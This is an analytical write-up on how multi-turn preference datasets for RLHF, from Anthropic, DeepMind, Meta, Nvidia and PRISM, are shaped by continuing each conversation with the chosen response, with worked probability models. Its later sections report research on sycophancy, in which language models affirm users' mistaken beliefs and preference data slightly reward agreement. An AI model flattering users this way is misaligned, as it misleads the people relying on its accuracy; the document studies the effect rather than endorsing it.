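# Path dependence in preference data when conversations continue with the chosen response

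## How a preference conversation is collected turn by turn

Preference data record people's choices between responses from a language model. Developers of chat models use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. In this last step, the first model is called the policy, meaning a distribution over possible responses given all the preceding text.

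Preference data is collected through comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and people (like the models that now do some of this work) find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one from scratch. The resulting judgement is only relative, and Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct, since it only has to beat the alternatives on the screen, all of which may be wrong.

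To collect a preference on a single question, a project shows a person the question and two answers and records the pick. Conversations are harder because the first three turns must exist before anyone can compare two responses to a fourth message. Some projects start from an existing conversation and ask for a preference only at its end, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from Nvidia, does with its multi-turn examples. Others have one person hold a live conversation and choose a response at every turn. This method dates from the early days of RLHF for chat models and is still in use. For example, annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced, pick a preferred response at each turn.

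### The interface

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of this process, built by Anthropic. A crowdworker types a message into a chat window, asking for help with any text-based task. Two responses appear, either from the same model or from two different ones. The worker chooses the more helpful and honest response, the conversation continues with it, and the worker writes the next message in reply. Two new responses then appear, and the process repeats. Workers on a separate task, which was to provoke bad behaviour, chose the more harmful response instead. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons, so the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's first batch come from roughly 11,000 conversations.

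Workers chose a point on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no position for a tie. Bai and colleagues told them to press a button near the middle when the two responses were equally good or bad, especially when both had serious problems. The researchers dropped every comparison with only the weakest preference and treated all the others as equal. The conversation still needed a response to continue from, so when both responses were flawed, presumably one of them stayed in the conversation even though the comparison was left out of the dataset. If so, a preference too weak to be included in the data could still determine what the worker and the model discussed next.

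Late in the project, some workers could also edit one of the two responses. When they did, the dataset recorded the edited text as better than the original, instead of which of the two model outputs was better. This affected less than 10% of the last batch.

The same person writes the messages, judges the responses and steers the conversation. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses to it, since people may reward a response for agreeing with them. Separating the two roles is awkward in a multi-turn conversation because a second person would have to judge each pair while the first waited. Lambert considers multi-turn collection not really practical if the writer cannot also do the labelling.

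The context is everything said in the conversation before the response being judged, including the user's latest message. A comparison is one context with two or more candidate responses and an annotator's preference among them. The annotator's pick is the chosen response, and the others are rejected responses. The continued response is the candidate that stays in the conversation and that the user replies to next. The continuation rule determines which candidate that is.

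In Anthropic's interface, the conversation always continues with the chosen response. This is the usual arrangement. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, the web version of the book's chapter on the subject, that when annotators give a preference on every response, the conversation "traditionally continues with the 'chosen' answer". Some published datasets, however, use a different continuation rule.

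### An invented conversation

Suppose a worker asks for a plain sponge cake recipe for a round tin 20 cm across. Response A lists four eggs and 200 g each of flour, butter and sugar, with short instructions. Response B lists the same quantities below three paragraphs on the history of sponge cake. She picks A, then writes that her tin is actually 25 cm across and asks how much more of each ingredient she needs.

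This time A's advice is to use about 1.5 times as much of everything, so six eggs and 300 g of the rest, because the area of the tin grows with the square of its width. B's advice is to use 1.25 times as much, so five eggs and 250 g, because 25 is 1.25 times 20. B is wrong, since the area is (25/20)², or about 1.56, times as large. She notices and picks A.

In her third message, she asks whether the baking time changes. One response recommends checking the cake at the usual time, because the batter is no deeper than before, and the other recommends allowing ten more minutes. Both are defensible, and she picks the first. Finally, she asks whether she can freeze half the cake. Both responses amount to yes, and she prefers the one with a tip about wrapping it.

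That makes four comparisons, and the one in the second turn matters most here. The dataset includes the five-egg answer, marked as rejected, but the conversation doesn't continue from it. The conversation therefore has no later turn in which the user reports that the cake came out a fifth too thin, the model has to trace the problem to its own arithmetic, and an annotator chooses between a response that admits the mistake and one that blames the oven. A context like this, in which an earlier assistant response was wrong, harmful or unhelpful and the conversation must go on from there, is a failure state. This conversation would have entered one if the five-egg answer had been chosen.

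### From one conversation to four training examples

Before training, developers usually cut such a conversation into separate examples, one for each comparison. Lambert calls this unrolling. Write $u_1$ to $u_4$ for the worker's four messages, $a_1$ to $a_4$ for the responses she chose and $b_1$ to $b_4$ for those she rejected. The cake conversation then becomes:

| Example | Context | Chosen | Rejected |
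|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1$ | $a_1$ | $b_1$ |
| 2 | $u_1, a_1, u_2$ | $a_2$ | $b_2$ |
| 3 | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3$ | $a_3$ | $b_3$ |
| 4 | $u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3, a_3, u_4$ | $a_4$ | $b_4$ |

The reward model takes in the context followed by one of the two responses and produces a single number, which Bai and colleagues read off at the end of the response. It does the same for the other response. If $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$ and $r$ is the score, the model's predicted probability that the annotator prefers $a_t$ is

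$$P(a_t \succ b_t \mid c_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(c_t,\,b_t) - r(c_t,\,a_t)}}$$

Equal scores give $a_t$ a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

Only the last response in each example gets a score. In example 3, the reward model's context includes the six-egg answer, but the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends only on how the two answers about baking time compare. The same is true of methods that train a policy directly on the pairs. According to Lambert, developers mask the earlier turns, so those turns affect the prediction but are not targets of it. The formula also uses only the difference between two scores in the same context. Adding ten points to every response in one context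 would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the training signal doesn't rank one context above another. The cake conversation gives a reward model evidence that the five-egg answer is the worse reply to $u_2$, but no direct evidence about what a good reply would look like after that answer. The model may still generalise correctly, but that ability would come from its earlier training as a language model, which included many corrections and apologies.

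Published data follow this format. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of Anthropic's released dataset, shows a sample pair whose chosen and rejected texts are the same until the last exchange. It reports that prompts in the helpful part average 2.3 turns. Unrolling should produce about this figure, because a conversation with four comparisons gives contexts of one, two, three and four user messages, or 2.5 on average. DeepMind used a similar format for its dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). It stored the conversation so far as the context and often showed annotators four options rather than two. It then paired the best option with each of the others, so one choice among four gave three training pairs with the same context and the same winner.

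### Present as an answer, absent as a context

In the table, the first chosen response, $a_1$, appears four times, once as an answer and three times as part of a context. The first rejected response, $b_1$, appears once, as an answer. Rejected responses never appear in a context, while chosen responses do so six times in this conversation and $T(T-1)/2$ times in a conversation of $T$ turns.

So it would be misleading to describe rejected responses as discarded. Each one is half of a comparison, and the reward model could not learn from the chosen response without it. What the dataset lacks is any conversation that goes on from a rejected response, and this gap carries over into the next stage of training. Bai and colleagues extracted the contexts from their comparisons and trained the policy to respond to those. A context that no annotator ever reached is therefore missing from the policy's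 practice as well, unless developers supply it from another source. (They did add prompts written by a language model.)

Lambert warns that developers must unroll conversations carefully to avoid biasing the training data, but does not specify the bias. One possible bias is that people who chat at length count for more, since a ten-turn conversation gives ten examples and a two-turn conversation gives two, even though the ten overlap so heavily that they are less informative than ten independent examples. Developers can correct this by giving long conversations less weight. Another possible bias is in which text gets repeated. Each later example repeats the conversation so far, which includes only the winning response from each earlier turn. Reweighting the examples from one conversation cannot correct this, because the conversation was never continued from the rejected responses.

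By the fourth turn, the worker has chosen between two responses three times, so her fourth message could have followed any of eight ($2^3$) assistant histories, of which the dataset contains one. Across all four turns, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible comparisons, and she made four of them. With four candidates per turn, as in much of the Sparrow data, the fourth turn has 64 possible histories.

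To collect all eight histories, someone would have to hold each missing conversation from the branching point onward. Had the worker been left with the five-egg answer, she would have written a different third message, and the model would have produced different candidates in reply. Even all fifteen comparisons would be a tiny sample, because the two candidates at each turn are drawn from an enormous number of responses the model might have written. Every dataset of conversations leaves out nearly all possible conversations, which is not a concern in itself. It is a concern here because an annotator's preference decided which response to keep, so the missing branches start from responses that somebody judged worse. If the choice had been random, the unexplored branches would on average resemble the explored ones.

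Path dependence here means that later comparisons depend on earlier picks. An early pick puts a particular text into the context and prompts the user's next message, both of which change what the model is likely to propose. It may also affect whether there is a later comparison at all, since a worker who has what she wanted can stop.

Anthropic's researchers suspected a version of this before they built the 2022 dataset. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they used the same kind of interface to rank models against each other. Two models each wrote one response to every message, and the researchers collected about 6,000 pairwise comparisons, roughly three to five per conversation. In a footnote, they suggested that there might be "subtle biases" because weaker models perform worse early in a conversation, which affects what can happen later in it. They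 did not estimate the size of these biases.

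## Which response is kept: the rules used in published datasets

Anthropic's interface kept the response the worker chose, and the worker wrote every user message. In some other projects, a language model writes the user messages, and in others nobody votes on the earlier turns.

The table below covers seven projects. Anthropic's helpfulness data, DeepMind's Sparrow, Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference and Meta's Community Alignment have already come up. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected preferences for its Llama 2 chat models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought 530 of them back two years later for a follow-up experiment.

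| Project | Who writes the user's messages | Candidates at each turn | What stays in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness data (2022) | Crowdworker | Two | Chosen response |
| Sparrow (2022) | A language model, with raters picking among its drafts | Two to five, mostly four | Chosen response and chosen user message |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Annotator | Two, from different model variants | Probably the chosen response |
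| PRISM (2024) | Participant | Up to four models at first, then two samples from one model | The highest-scoring model |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | ChatGPT users, in earlier conversations | Two, at the last turn only | A newly generated response that nobody voted on |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Annotator, often after a ready-made opening | Four, from one model | Chosen response, judging by how the data are stored |
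| PRISM-X (2026) | Participant | One from each of four models | Each model's own response |

### Sparrow: raters choose the user's messages too

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* describes the preference task used for Sparrow, a dialogue agent for answering factual questions. A rater reads an unfinished dialogue and picks the best of several candidates for the next message, and the dialogue continues from that candidate. Unusually, a language model also writes the user's messages, so on the user's turn the rater picks the best of several candidate user messages.

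Selection therefore acts on both sides of the conversation. Suppose the five-egg cake answer had stayed in a dialogue. A real cook might have baked the cake and come back annoyed, questioned the arithmetic, or noticed nothing. In Sparrow's task, her reaction would appear only if the model drafted it and a rater, who hadn't baked the cake, chose it over the other drafts. It is hard to say what "best" means for a user's message, but raters probably lean towards clear and sensible questions. If so, confused or irritable messages will be rarer in these contexts than in real use.

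DeepMind trained its reward models on about 50,000 of these comparisons, nearly two thirds of which had four candidates. In an evaluation with three candidates, raters agreed on the best response 67% of the time, excluding ties. If that rate held at every pick, two raters who started from the same opening message and picked an answer, a follow-up question and another answer would still be in the same conversation only about 30% of the time (0.67³).

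Raters could also mark every candidate as bad. In training, DeepMind treated this as if there were an extra option with an average score, which pushed the scores of the real candidates below average. The label changes only the scores, so any dialogue that continues must still continue from one of the bad candidates.

DeepMind ran a separate task in which people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as the one against giving financial advice. Participants wrote their own messages but did not choose between responses, so the dialogues contain no comparisons and whatever Sparrow answered stayed in the conversation. The task produced 14,576 dialogues, and the share of ratings that recorded a violation ranged from 8% to 41% across rules. Some of these dialogues presumably continued after the violation, but each rating records whether Sparrow broke the rule at any point in the dialogue,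 so recovering well afterwards does not directly improve the rating.

### PRISM: the opening turn decides the model

In PRISM, a participant writes an opening message, and up to four of 21 models reply. The participant rates each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface records as a score from 1 to 100 but doesn't display. The model with the highest score continues the conversation, and the software breaks ties at random. From the second turn on, the participant rates two replies at a time, both sampled from that model. Presumably the higher-rated reply stays in the context.

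PRISM's 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 turns, and only the opening turns compare different models. The other 71% compare responses from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that two samples from one model are more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that scores differ less after the opening turn. Because PRISM always switches from four models to one at the second turn, its data can't show whether conversations also settle down as they go on.

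A model appears in a conversation's later turns only if it won the opening. If the 21 models appeared equally often, each answered roughly 1,500 openings (8,011 × 4/21). A model that won 40% of them would have about 600 conversations with later turns, while one that won 10% would have about 150. Those 150 are a poor sample of how the weaker model handles a second turn, because they are the conversations in which its first answer suited the participant best. Averaging the later scores by model would probably make the weak models look better than they are.

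*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* notes in a footnote that PRISM's candidates after the opening turn all come from the model the participant preferred at the start. This limits what other researchers can do with the data. Meta's team used only the opening turns when it ran experiments on PRISM before building Community Alignment.

The random tie-break is a small exception to selection by preference. When two models tie for the top score, the participant continues with one of them chosen at random. A researcher could use these ties to estimate how much the choice affects the rest of the conversation, but not to study conversations that continue from a worse response, because the participant gave both models the same score.

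### Llama 2: how much the choice can prevent

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Over 14 weekly batches, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns, compared with 3.0 in Anthropic's data. Touvron and colleagues do not specify which response the conversation continues from, but it is probably the chosen one, since that was already the convention.

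Projects that let annotators edit a response must also decide which version the conversation continues from. Bai and colleagues recorded an edited response as better than the original, but that label doesn't determine which one is kept. If the edited version is kept, the next message replies to text that a person partly wrote, which could move the contexts even further from what the model would produce by itself. If the original is kept, the conversation continues from the response recorded as worse, which could produce a few of the continuations that the usual rule leaves out.

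Meta's safety data give an idea of how often the choice between two responses could have kept a conversation safe. Annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe, with these results:

| Chosen response | Other response | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Meta excluded comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In fewer than one in five of the remaining comparisons, the choice could determine whether the next context contained a new unsafe response. In 35%, both responses were unsafe, so any conversation that continued had a new unsafe response in its context whichever one was chosen. Annotators were instructed to focus on adversarial prompts, so this figure does not show how often both responses are unsafe in ordinary use. But in any dataset, keeping the chosen response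 avoids a bad context only when at least one candidate is good.

The quality gap between the candidates also shrank as Llama 2-Chat improved. A growing share of comparisons received the weakest rating, "negligibly better / unsure", which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good responses. When candidates are that close, keeping the chosen response does little to improve the context, though it can still change the conversation's topic.

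### Community Alignment: many people continue from one opening

In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four responses at each of two to four turns. For each turn, the codebook lists the prompt, the four responses and the preferred response, but has no separate entry for the response kept in the conversation. That layout makes sense if the conversation always continues with the preferred response.

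One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes all the candidates. At the opening turn, it writes three together, under an instruction to make them represent diverse values, and adds an ordinary answer as the fourth. On later turns, it writes all four together under that instruction. As a result, the annotator is often choosing between outlooks rather than between a good answer and a bad one. If the opening message is about coping with a loss, one response might offer religious comfort and another secular advice, and the annotator replies to the one they pick. Meta also told annotators to keep all their prompts related to each other, which ties the later messages more closely to the opening exchange.

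About 69% of the 90,256 conversations begin with a ready-made prompt. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of four responses. When they disagreed and each continued from their own choice, the dataset gained follow-up messages to several responses to the same prompt, including responses that other annotators had rejected. The result resembles a conversation tree, although Meta had several people judge the same responses to study how preferences differ between people.

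Coverage is uneven because a response with an obvious mistake, which nobody prefers, still gets no reply. The branches are also hard to compare. The people who continue from the religious answer are the ones who liked it, so any difference between the two sets of follow-ups may come from the people rather than the responses.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: contexts that nobody voted on

Nobody judges the earlier assistant turns in Nvidia's dataset, so they aren't selected by preference. The prompts come from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Nvidia did not want ChatGPT's writing in its data, even as context, so it used its own pool of 17 models to write new assistant turns between the original user messages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls this step in-filling. Annotators see only the new assistant turns, and they compare two responses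 to the final message. The 40,476 samples have contexts averaging 3.5 turns.

Under this procedure, a bad answer can stay in the context without having won a vote. If one of the 17 models had written the five-egg answer as a middle turn, later responses would have had to continue from it. The conversation can also become incoherent, because the user was replying to different text. She might ask "why only five eggs?" after a new answer that recommends six, or thank the assistant for a table that the new answer doesn't contain. If a new answer contains a mistake, she doesn't complain about it, because she never saw that answer.

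In-filling therefore produces contexts that contain errors but breaks the connection between an error and the user's reaction. Such data could still teach a model to notice its own earlier mistake when the user hasn't, but it is less suitable for teaching the model how to respond to a user who has just found one.

Nvidia also removed every sample for which any annotator marked neither response as valid. This may well improve the quality of the remaining data, but it also removes comparisons in which both responses failed. If both responses fail more often when the context is confusing or already contains errors, the filter removes a disproportionate number of such contexts.

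*InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that combine text and images, also builds its conversations automatically, using an agent-based workflow that expands each seed question into at least eight multi-turn examples. People judge the responses at each turn and rate the conversation as a whole. The overall rating can capture what a single-turn comparison misses, such as a response that looked better at first but led to a less useful conversation.

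### When two models share a conversation

Researchers also use turn-by-turn comparisons to rank models, and the continuation rule affects how fair the ranking is. In Anthropic's 2021 comparisons, two models answered each message and the conversation continued with the preferred response. From the second turn on, each model was therefore continuing a conversation that might contain the other model's responses.

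Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 75% of comparisons, whatever the context. At the fourth turn, the three earlier responses in the conversation come from:

| Author of the three earlier responses | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The strong model only | 42% (0.75³) |
| Both models | 56% |
| The weak model only | 1.6% (0.25³) |

The comparison therefore almost never tests the weak model on a conversation history made up of its own responses. If the weak model's main fault is making early mistakes that spoil the rest of a conversation, this design hides much of the damage, because the strong model's answer usually replaces the mistake before the next turn. In mixed conversations, the strong model sometimes has to continue from the weak model's responses. Both effects would tend to make the two models look closer than they would in separate conversations, though the size of the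 effect is hard to estimate.

DeepMind evaluated Sparrow in a similar way, comparing each version with two baselines in the same dialogue. One baseline always searched the web and the other never did. A shared history lets the rater compare the responses directly, because all the models answer the same message in the same context.

To help keep its comparison of Llama 2-Chat with other models fair, Meta built the multi-turn prompts in four ways. Annotators built some conversations with ChatGPT alone and others with Llama 2-Chat alone. In a third group, they kept the better of the two models' responses at each turn. In the fourth, the two models alternated, so each response was kept regardless of its quality. Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT showed no trend with the number of turns. This is mildly reassuring, but separate win rates for the four groups would show more directly whether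 the way the conversations were built affected the results.

In PRISM-X, each model's conversation continued from that model's own responses. Each participant wrote one opening message, saw a response from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then continued talking to all four in separate panels for at least two minutes, and finally ranked and rated the four conversations. Kirk and colleagues recorded the first pick before the conversations diverged, so the data include both a comparison of responses in a shared context and a judgement of each conversation as a whole.

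Each participant did this four times, so 530 people could produce up to 8,480 conversations, and the dataset has 8,473. Only one opening response in each set of four was the favourite, so more than 6,300 conversations begin with a response the participant had passed over. Participants were told to talk to each model enough to form an opinion, so many of these conversations should include a participant's reply to a rejected response. Under PRISM's original rule, the rejected opening responses would have had no replies.

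Separate histories make individual turns harder to compare. By the third message, a participant may be asking one model about her job and another about her sister, so a difference in their answers could come from the questions rather than the models. She also decides how many turns each model gets, and may have only a short conversation with one she dislikes. Many of the losing responses in PRISM-X were probably acceptable ones that the participant liked a little less, because all four models were versions of Llama with different fine-tuning or instructions.

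## How repeated selection changes the contexts of later turns

Continuing with the preferred response changes little at a single turn, because the choice is only between two or four responses that the model would have written anyway. But every later context contains the earlier choices, so these small changes multiply over the conversation.

### The continued response at one turn

Write $h$ for the context and $p(y \mid h)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ in that context. The interface shows two independent samples from $p$, and a rater picks one. Let $W(y \mid h)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats another sample from $p$, with a tie counting as half a win. Response $y$ can become the continued response in two ways, by appearing first and winning or by appearing second and winning. Each has probability $p(y \mid h)\,W(y \mid h)$, so the continued response has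 the distribution

$$s(y \mid h) = 2\,p(y \mid h)\,W(y \mid h)$$

A response that wins half of its comparisons is as common after selection as before. If the five-egg answer from the cake conversation would beat another sample only one time in ten, its share of the responses kept in the conversation would be one fifth of its share of the responses the model writes.

The formula is a special case of best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution for any n, assuming a scorer that makes no mistakes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for raters who make mistakes, but fewer when one candidate is far better.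 It studies image generators that developers retrain on the pictures users picked, but the step from candidates to chosen sample is the same.

Since $W$ is never more than 1, selection between two candidates can at most double a response's probability, though it can reduce it almost to zero. With n candidates, selection can multiply the probability by at most n. A response that the model hardly ever proposes therefore stays rare however much people like it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that, on everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary samples from one model included a response that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that stressed economic and physical security 30% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Many of the people surveyed leaned towards such responses, but annotators cannot take a conversation in a direction that none of the candidates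 offers.

### From one turn to a whole conversation

The next context consists of $h$, the continued response and the user's next message. Assume for now that users reply to a given history in the same way whether or not a rater selected it. The probabilities of the user's messages then cancel when we compare conversations with and without selection, which leaves one factor per assistant turn:

$$\frac{\text{probability of the history with selection}}{\text{probability without selection}} = \prod_{t} 2\,W(y_t \mid h_t)$$

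After three turns, selection can make a history at most eight times as common as it would otherwise be, but there is no limit on how much rarer it can make one. For example, a history of three responses that each win one comparison in ten becomes 125 times rarer.

A standard summary of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average logarithm of this ratio over the conversations that selection produces. To find its value for one turn, rank all the policy's possible responses from worst to best, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's output that a response beats. Without selection, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A perfect rater always picks the better response, so if there are no ties, $W$ equals $u$ and selection multiplies the probability by $2u$. The divergence is then

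$$\int_0^1 2u \ln(2u)\,du = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$$

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time diverges from a fair coin by about the same amount. The continued response would beat a fresh sample from the same model in at most two-thirds of comparisons.

For n candidates, the corresponding expression is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, although researchers had long treated it as exact. It is close to the true value when the model has many possible responses and each is unlikely, as with most open-ended questions.

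KL divergences add along a sequence, so each turn contributes its own amount. Beirami and colleagues prove a parallel result for programs that build a single response in blocks and keep the best of n candidates for each block. There, the bound for the whole response is the bound for one block times the expected number of blocks. Applied to turns, it gives these upper limits:

| Candidates at each turn | Divergence per turn (nats) | Total at the fourth comparison, after three choices |
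|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.91 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 5.51 |

The last row matters because of how Anthropic collected its second batch of data, 52,000 helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues used a system that usually generated 16 drafts, and a preference model selected among them before the worker saw anything. If each response on the screen was the best of 16 drafts, the preference model's selection could have moved the conversation more than nine times as far from the underlying model as the worker's choice between two responses.

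The assumption about users may fail, because the worker has read the rejected response too. She may ask the model to lay out its next answer "like the other one", or mention a fact that only the rejected response contained. In that case, the user's messages add their own divergence, which can't be negative, so the total for the whole conversation would be higher than the total from the assistant's turns alone.

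### A worked example with flawed responses

KL divergence counts every difference, including ones that don't matter. We can examine how selection affects mistakes in particular with an illustrative model whose responses are each flawed with probability 0.3, regardless of what came before.

A perfect rater continues from a flawed response only when both candidates are flawed, which happens 9% of the time (0.3²). Exactly one of the two is flawed in 42% of pairs. A rater who is right on 75% of these mixed pairs keeps the flawed response in the other quarter, which adds 10.5 points and brings her total to 19.5%. The chance that the history contains at least one flaw is then:

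| Assistant responses so far | No selection | Rater right on 75% of mixed pairs | Perfect rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 35% | 17% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 31% |
| 8 | 94% | 82% | 53% |

Even with a perfect rater, about half of the conversations contain at least one flaw after eight turns. But selection makes histories with several flaws far rarer. Without selection, 81 conversations in 10,000 would have four flawed responses in a row. With the 75% rater there would be about 14, and with a perfect rater fewer than one.

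Flaws may also persist. A model that has misread the question may go on misreading it, and one that has given a wrong figure may use that figure in later answers. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.6 after a flawed response and 0.3 after a sound one. In a long conversation without selection, the share of flawed turns $f$ settles where

$$f = 0.6f + 0.3(1-f)$$

which gives 43%. A perfect rater squares both probabilities, so the equation becomes $f = 0.36f + 0.09(1-f)$, and the share falls to 12%. With the 75% rater it is 27%.

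Selection removes some flawed responses directly and also leaves the model in better contexts, where it generates fewer flawed responses. With a perfect rater, 34% of the candidates shown to the rater are flawed, compared with 43% of the responses in conversations without selection. The model therefore looks more reliable during data collection than it would in conversations that always continue with its first response. Both turns are flawed in 26% of consecutive pairs without selection and in about 4% with a perfect rater.

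The 0.6 is invented, and an error could instead make later errors less likely. A user who spots an error will often point it out, and the model may then be more careful. Habits of style probably persist more reliably than mistakes, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. If the first answer is a long list of bullet points, later answers are likely to use them too.

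### Selection on length, style and agreement

Nothing in the formula requires the rater to reward quality. Let $g(y)$ be any measurable trait of a response, such as its length in words. Every comparison has one winner (or two half-winners), so the average of $W$ over the policy's responses is exactly one half. It follows that

$$\text{average of } g \text{ after selection} - \text{average before} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(g, W)$$

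A trait becomes more common in the contexts of later turns if responses with more of it tend to win. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the equivalent result for choosing the best of any number of candidates. This can happen even if raters don't care about the trait. For example, if thorough answers win and thorough answers are long, length increases too. Lambert names wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

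Selection can favor mistakes in the same way. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts closely, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Even a broken link can make a response look better supported. For flaws like this, continuing with the chosen response would make later contexts worse than continuing with one picked at random.

Agreement with the user is the most researched trait. The best-known early result comes from a paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm what the user believes at the expense of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and that, in existing preference data, they found people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

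Newer work suggests that the preference is real but fairly small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with a claim in the user's message, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied it to Anthropic's data, to Community Alignment, and to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between responses that usually come from two different models. The last column below is the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable response, leaving out pairs with equal grades:

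| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In the simple model, if 30% of candidates agree with the user, the 59% rate would raise the share of agreeing responses among those chosen to 34% at each turn. After four turns, the chance of at least one agreeing response in the history would be 81% instead of 76%. This effect is small compared with that of a perfect rater on visible flaws, who in the same model reduces the chance of at least one flawed response in the history from 76% to 31%.

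Much of this agreement is also appropriate, because the user is often right. On correct factual claims, the more agreeable response had a lead of about 14 percentage points in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. (The lead is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, with ties included.) Agreement is more worrying when the user is wrong, and there the datasets differ. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a lead of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable response was slightly ahead. In a setting like Chatbot Arena's, a conversation that opens with such a claim is noticeably more likely to continue from a response that endorses it. The user may then build on the endorsement, and the next two candidate responses both have to deal with a claim that the assistant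 has already accepted.

Counting responses that openly agree may miss part of selection's effect on later contexts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 5.93% of the chosen responses in its preference pairs showed agreement, compared with 6.41% of the rejected ones. By that count, selection would make agreement slightly rarer, but a model trained on the pairs learned sycophancy. The paper suggests that a faint signal may be spread over many examples. If so, the contexts that selection produces could carry the same signal, though the paper did not test this.

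### When the same person writes and chooses

The simple model treats each choice as if an average rater made it. When one worker makes every choice in a conversation, the model omits an effect that depends on that worker's taste.

Suppose half of a model's responses are long and half are short. When a pair contains one of each, half of the workers choose the long one 90% of the time, and the other half choose the short one just as often. The dataset as a whole shows no preference for length, and half of the continued responses are long. But a worker who likes long answers continues from a long one 70% of the time, while a worker who likes short answers continues from a long one 30% of the time. After four turns, 25% of conversations contain only long or only short responses. If a different worker, picked at random, made each choice, the figure would be 12.5%.

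An average close to zero can therefore hide a good deal of sorting within conversations. In Community Alignment, agreement has a small overall lead, but this comes from annotators with deliberately varied values choosing among deliberately varied responses. Some may consistently choose agreement and others may consistently avoid it. Sorting also creates a correlation between annotators' tastes and the contexts they judge. In conversations full of long answers, many judgements will come from people who like long answers and few from people who like short ones. A reward model trained without annotator identities may learn to favour long answers once the conversation is already long.

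The effect is stronger when a few people provide most of the data. Bai and colleagues report that at one stage, roughly 20 workers provided about 80% of their data. The researchers kept working with people from this group because the workers' conversations were sophisticated and varied, not because their choices agreed with anyone else's. In a later comparison on about 320 samples, workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time.

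There is some evidence that people who take part in a conversation judge it differently from people who only read it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers held 314 conversations of about ten turns each with a chatbot and rated them afterwards. Three outside raters then scored 96 of the conversations. Their liking for a conversation correlated only weakly with the participant's, at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for those about factual topics. Participants' liking correlated strongly with how much they felt the chatbot's style matched their own (0.75 and 0.67), but had almost no relation to the raters' view of whether the styles matched.

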